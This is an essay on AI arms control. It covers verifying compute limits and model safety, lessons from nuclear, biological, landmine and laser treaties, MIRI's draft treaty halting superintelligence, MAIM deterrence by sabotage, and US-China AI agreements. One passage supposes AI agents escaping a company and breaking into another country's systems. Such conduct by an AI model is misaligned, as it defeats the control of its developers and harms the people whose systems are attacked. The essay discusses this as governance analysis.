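Inspectors could also test a model's behaviour, for example by checking whether it helps people make biological weapons. They would first have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the developer used. Even then, they would learn only how it behaved in those tests. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state could pass every agreed check with an unsafe model if the rules measured the wrong thing.

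Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They could tell them apart by measuring radiation from the warheads, because the SS-20 carried three and the SS-25 carried one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that there is no equivalent for AI that experts would generally accept. Researchers are trying to read a model's intentions from its internal workings, but their methods cannot yet settle a dispute between governments. A treaty that limits computing power is therefore easier to enforce than one that requires models to be safe.

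### Why weapons are harder to inspect

A large data centre needs chips, electricity, cooling and staff, all of which leave traces. Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to verify, because an autonomous drone may look the same as a remotely piloted one. CNAS points out that a state could show inspectors compliant software and update it after they left. It could change thousands of weapons this way much faster than it could build as many missiles. Letting a rival read the code could also reveal how to defeat the weapon, so even an honest state has a reason to refuse.

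States could get around this by regulating things that other states can observe. They could ban all small armed drones, for instance, instead of trying to identify the autonomous ones. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads. A drone ban would be simple to verify, but it would also prohibit the remotely piloted drones that Ukraine depends on. States could instead agree on rules for visible behaviour, such as how uncrewed ships approach other vessels, although software could change that behaviour too.

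Devices that continuously monitor a weapon's software could also raise false alarms. CNAS describes a scenario in which a state installs an innocent update just before a war, and its rival takes the resulting alarm as proof of cheating. Limits on large training runs are therefore easier to verify than limits on existing weapons, even though a ban on superintelligence sounds more ambitious.

### Would there be time to respond?

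Detecting a violation helps only if other states can still respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. At first the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. It has less to copy as it gets closer, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later can advance faster. By month 24, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months. Less warning time requires closer monitoring, which costs more, and after 18.9 months the monitoring would cost more than a country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes an agreement unworkable from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even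 at the start of the pause.

The dates are illustrative, like the figures in Gan's model of competing companies. This model also leaves out the risk that inspections might reveal military secrets, which could make an agreement harder to reach. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a long pause should also limit the production of new chips. Otherwise, both sides would build up the means to break the agreement quickly.

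### What past arms control suggests

In the CNAS study, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth judge a proposed limit by whether it is desirable and feasible. It is desirable if states think a weapon's harm outweighs its military value, and military value usually matters most. It is feasible if the rule is clear, states can follow it in practice, they can see whether others comply, and only a few countries need to agree. States also comply because they fear a rival would retaliate in kind. Legal status matters little, since states have broken binding treaties and kept informal promises.

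The 1995 ban on blinding lasers meets most of these conditions. Armies lost little, because they may still use lasers that dazzle temporarily. The rule is simple, and it depends on what a weapon is meant to do, so engineers cannot easily make it obsolete. It has held so far without formal inspections. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would also be fairly simple, but armies would have to give up weapons they may consider much more useful.

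The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a more worrying precedent. It banned a class of weapons but created no inspection system, partly because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran a huge weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

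CNAS still counts the modern bans on biological and chemical weapons among the most successful arms agreements, because most states have obeyed them. A treaty against superintelligence would need better compliance, because if a single uncontrolled system could endanger everyone, one violation as large as the Soviet Union's could defeat the treaty's purpose.

More than 160 states joined the 1997 landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty still made mines harder to defend politically, and it probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions easier to negotiate. In 2025, however, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave because they feared an attack from Russia. Their decision supports the objection that countries will not give up a useful weapon for long when a dangerous neighbour keeps it. Members of an autonomous weapons treaty written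 outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could leave for the same reason.

Nuclear test limits worked best when states chose rules they could check. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which could be detected from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty capping underground explosions at 150 kilotons, then argued for years about whether Soviet tests had exceeded the cap. American estimates were sometimes too high because the rock at the two countries' test sites carried shock waves differently. The treaty took effect in 1990, after both sides had agreed to measure large explosions on site.

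A computing threshold resembles the 150-kiloton cap because both use a number as a proxy for danger. But a training run is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, because it happens inside a building and doesn't shake the ground. A computing threshold would also become outdated, since a training run of fixed size produces a more capable model every year, while a 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful now as it was in 1974. An AI treaty would need a quick way to lower its threshold and, as the dispute over Soviet tests suggests, a way to settle false accusations.

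### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Their draft would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition that other countries could join. It is more detailed than an earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

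The coalition would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with more than 16 H100 equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The 16-chip threshold is reasonable because that many chips would take about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The treaty would outlaw research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify.

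The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving safety problems and governments had dealt with misuse and concentrated power. Members would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that refused to join or broke the rules. They could then disrupt its project, which might in practice mean sabotage or an attack.

The limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is very strict. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would allow up to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousand times more. Nobody knows how much computation is dangerous, so a low threshold leaves a margin for error, but it also gives inspectors more to find. The draft regulates clusters about 600 times smaller than the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, so verification would depend on chip records,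 informants and spies. Its research ban would be even harder to verify, because small experiments are almost impossible to find.

Supporters of an agreement can reply that small-scale cheating might not produce a superintelligence, and that the threat of prison would discourage most researchers. This is a reasonable argument about companies and universities, but it is less convincing for a government that secretly protects its own scientists.

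Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI and could expose secrets or help authoritarian governments. They reply that superintelligence would probably concentrate far more power in very few hands. This reply depends on companies being able to build superintelligence soon, and someone who doubts that they can would see a great deal of surveillance in return for little safety. Even someone who expects very powerful AI soon may reject a pause, as Amodei does.

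The United States' lead over China in AI may be small. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If so, the United States would lose little by stopping at the same time as China but would take a serious risk by stopping first. MIRI admits that neither government is currently willing to sign an agreement and proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

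### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a different way to restrain rivals. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. They expect that a state that tries to dominate the world with AI will provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, and that knowing this should deter every state from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

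*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how a state might escalate from cyberattacks or corrupting a rival's model to, in an extreme case, destroying data centres or chip factories. States have sabotaged dangerous projects before, as the United States and Israel did with cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. They can threaten sabotage without a treaty or trust. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that powerful states would probably make such threats anyway, and that the right precautions could make those threats more stable.

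MAIM does not avoid the verification problem, because a state can deter a project only if it knows about it. Arnold's central criticism in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Nuclear retaliation would follow an unmistakable attack, but under MAIM a government would have to attack based on an estimate of what a rival's model might soon be able to do. It could start a war over an ordinary product if it overestimated, or act too late if it waited for certainty.

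States would also protect their projects against sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if data centres could withstand cyberattacks and other covert methods, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Even a successful strike might not stop a project for long if copies of the model survived elsewhere. MAIM is meant to deter a rival's bid for dominance, so it does little to prevent an accident in a project that nobody considered threatening.

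MIRI's treaty also relies on threats if diplomacy fails, but it would first give governments inspections and a shared definition of a violation, which would make a mistaken attack less likely. MAIM has the advantage that it could begin without China's consent.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed on little about AI, and on nothing that includes inspections. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Express Tribune reported that China called the latter simply an AI dialogue.

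The incident channel could be useful even if the dialogue achieves nothing else. If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into Chinese systems, a quick warning could stop China from mistaking the break-in for an attack by the US government, provided China believed the warning. Both countries benefit from such warnings, so neither has to trust the other very much.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". No known written statement records this understanding. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff (2026), but that phrase does not mention military decisions.

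Bessent's two descriptions also differ in scope, since the first covers every military decision and the second would allow a drone to choose its own target in a small battle. Neither specifies whether a person must approve an attack or only supervise it, and a rival could hardly observe whether the other side was keeping the promise. CNAS says limits on AI in nuclear command would be hard to observe too. Both governments may keep the promise anyway, because neither wants software to start a war without its leaders' approval.

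*Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Bessent was asked how this agreement fitted with the race for better AI. He said the two were "very different". Of the race, he said, "We must stay ahead." He said human involvement in major operations had "nothing to do with competition". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres.

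Bessent's distinction is sound for the narrow promise he described. Requiring a commander to approve major operations delays them very little and does not slow the development of new models. By drawing the distinction, Bessent also conceded that the United States could accept some limits on military AI without losing its lead. He gave no sign of accepting limits on development, which would affect the race directly. Trump was blunter about the stakes, saying that "whoever wins SI wins", although he also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi.

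### Would a weapons treaty prepare the way for limits on AGI?

Some campaigners want a treaty on autonomous weapons partly as practice for controlling AGI. Both problems involve rival states, secrecy and systems that may behave unpredictably. A weapons treaty would establish that some decisions should stay with people, and diplomats would gain experience they could use later. CNAS supports part of this argument, noting that successful agreements have often built on earlier ones, as the ban on cluster munitions did.

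Sceptics object that the first to build AGI may well be a company trying to sell software or automate research, and a treaty about warfare would not apply to it. They also worry that campaigners would use up political goodwill on a rule with little effect, such as a purely formal requirement for human approval. Supporters answer that the supply of goodwill is not fixed and that one agreement can make the next easier. The history of arms control gives this some support, but only in cases where the earlier agreement worked.

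The technical skills would transfer poorly. Inspectors who learned to check a drone's software would know little about tracking chips or measuring a data centre's power use. The negotiations also differ, because an effective weapons treaty needs many countries that make or buy drones, while the United States and China could start to limit frontier training between themselves. Diplomats at the CCW have mostly gained experience in avoiding a decision, and in November they agreed only to keep working on an instrument by consensus.

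Its failure so far is therefore weak evidence that limits on AGI are impossible. States are resisting rules on weapons that already help them fight and that rivals could secretly modify. A limit on very large training runs would be easier to check, and governments that feared losing control of AI would have a stronger common reason to accept it. A joint test of monitoring equipment by American and Chinese engineers in one data centre would be better practice, because they could learn whether it detects a hidden training run without exposing commercial secrets.
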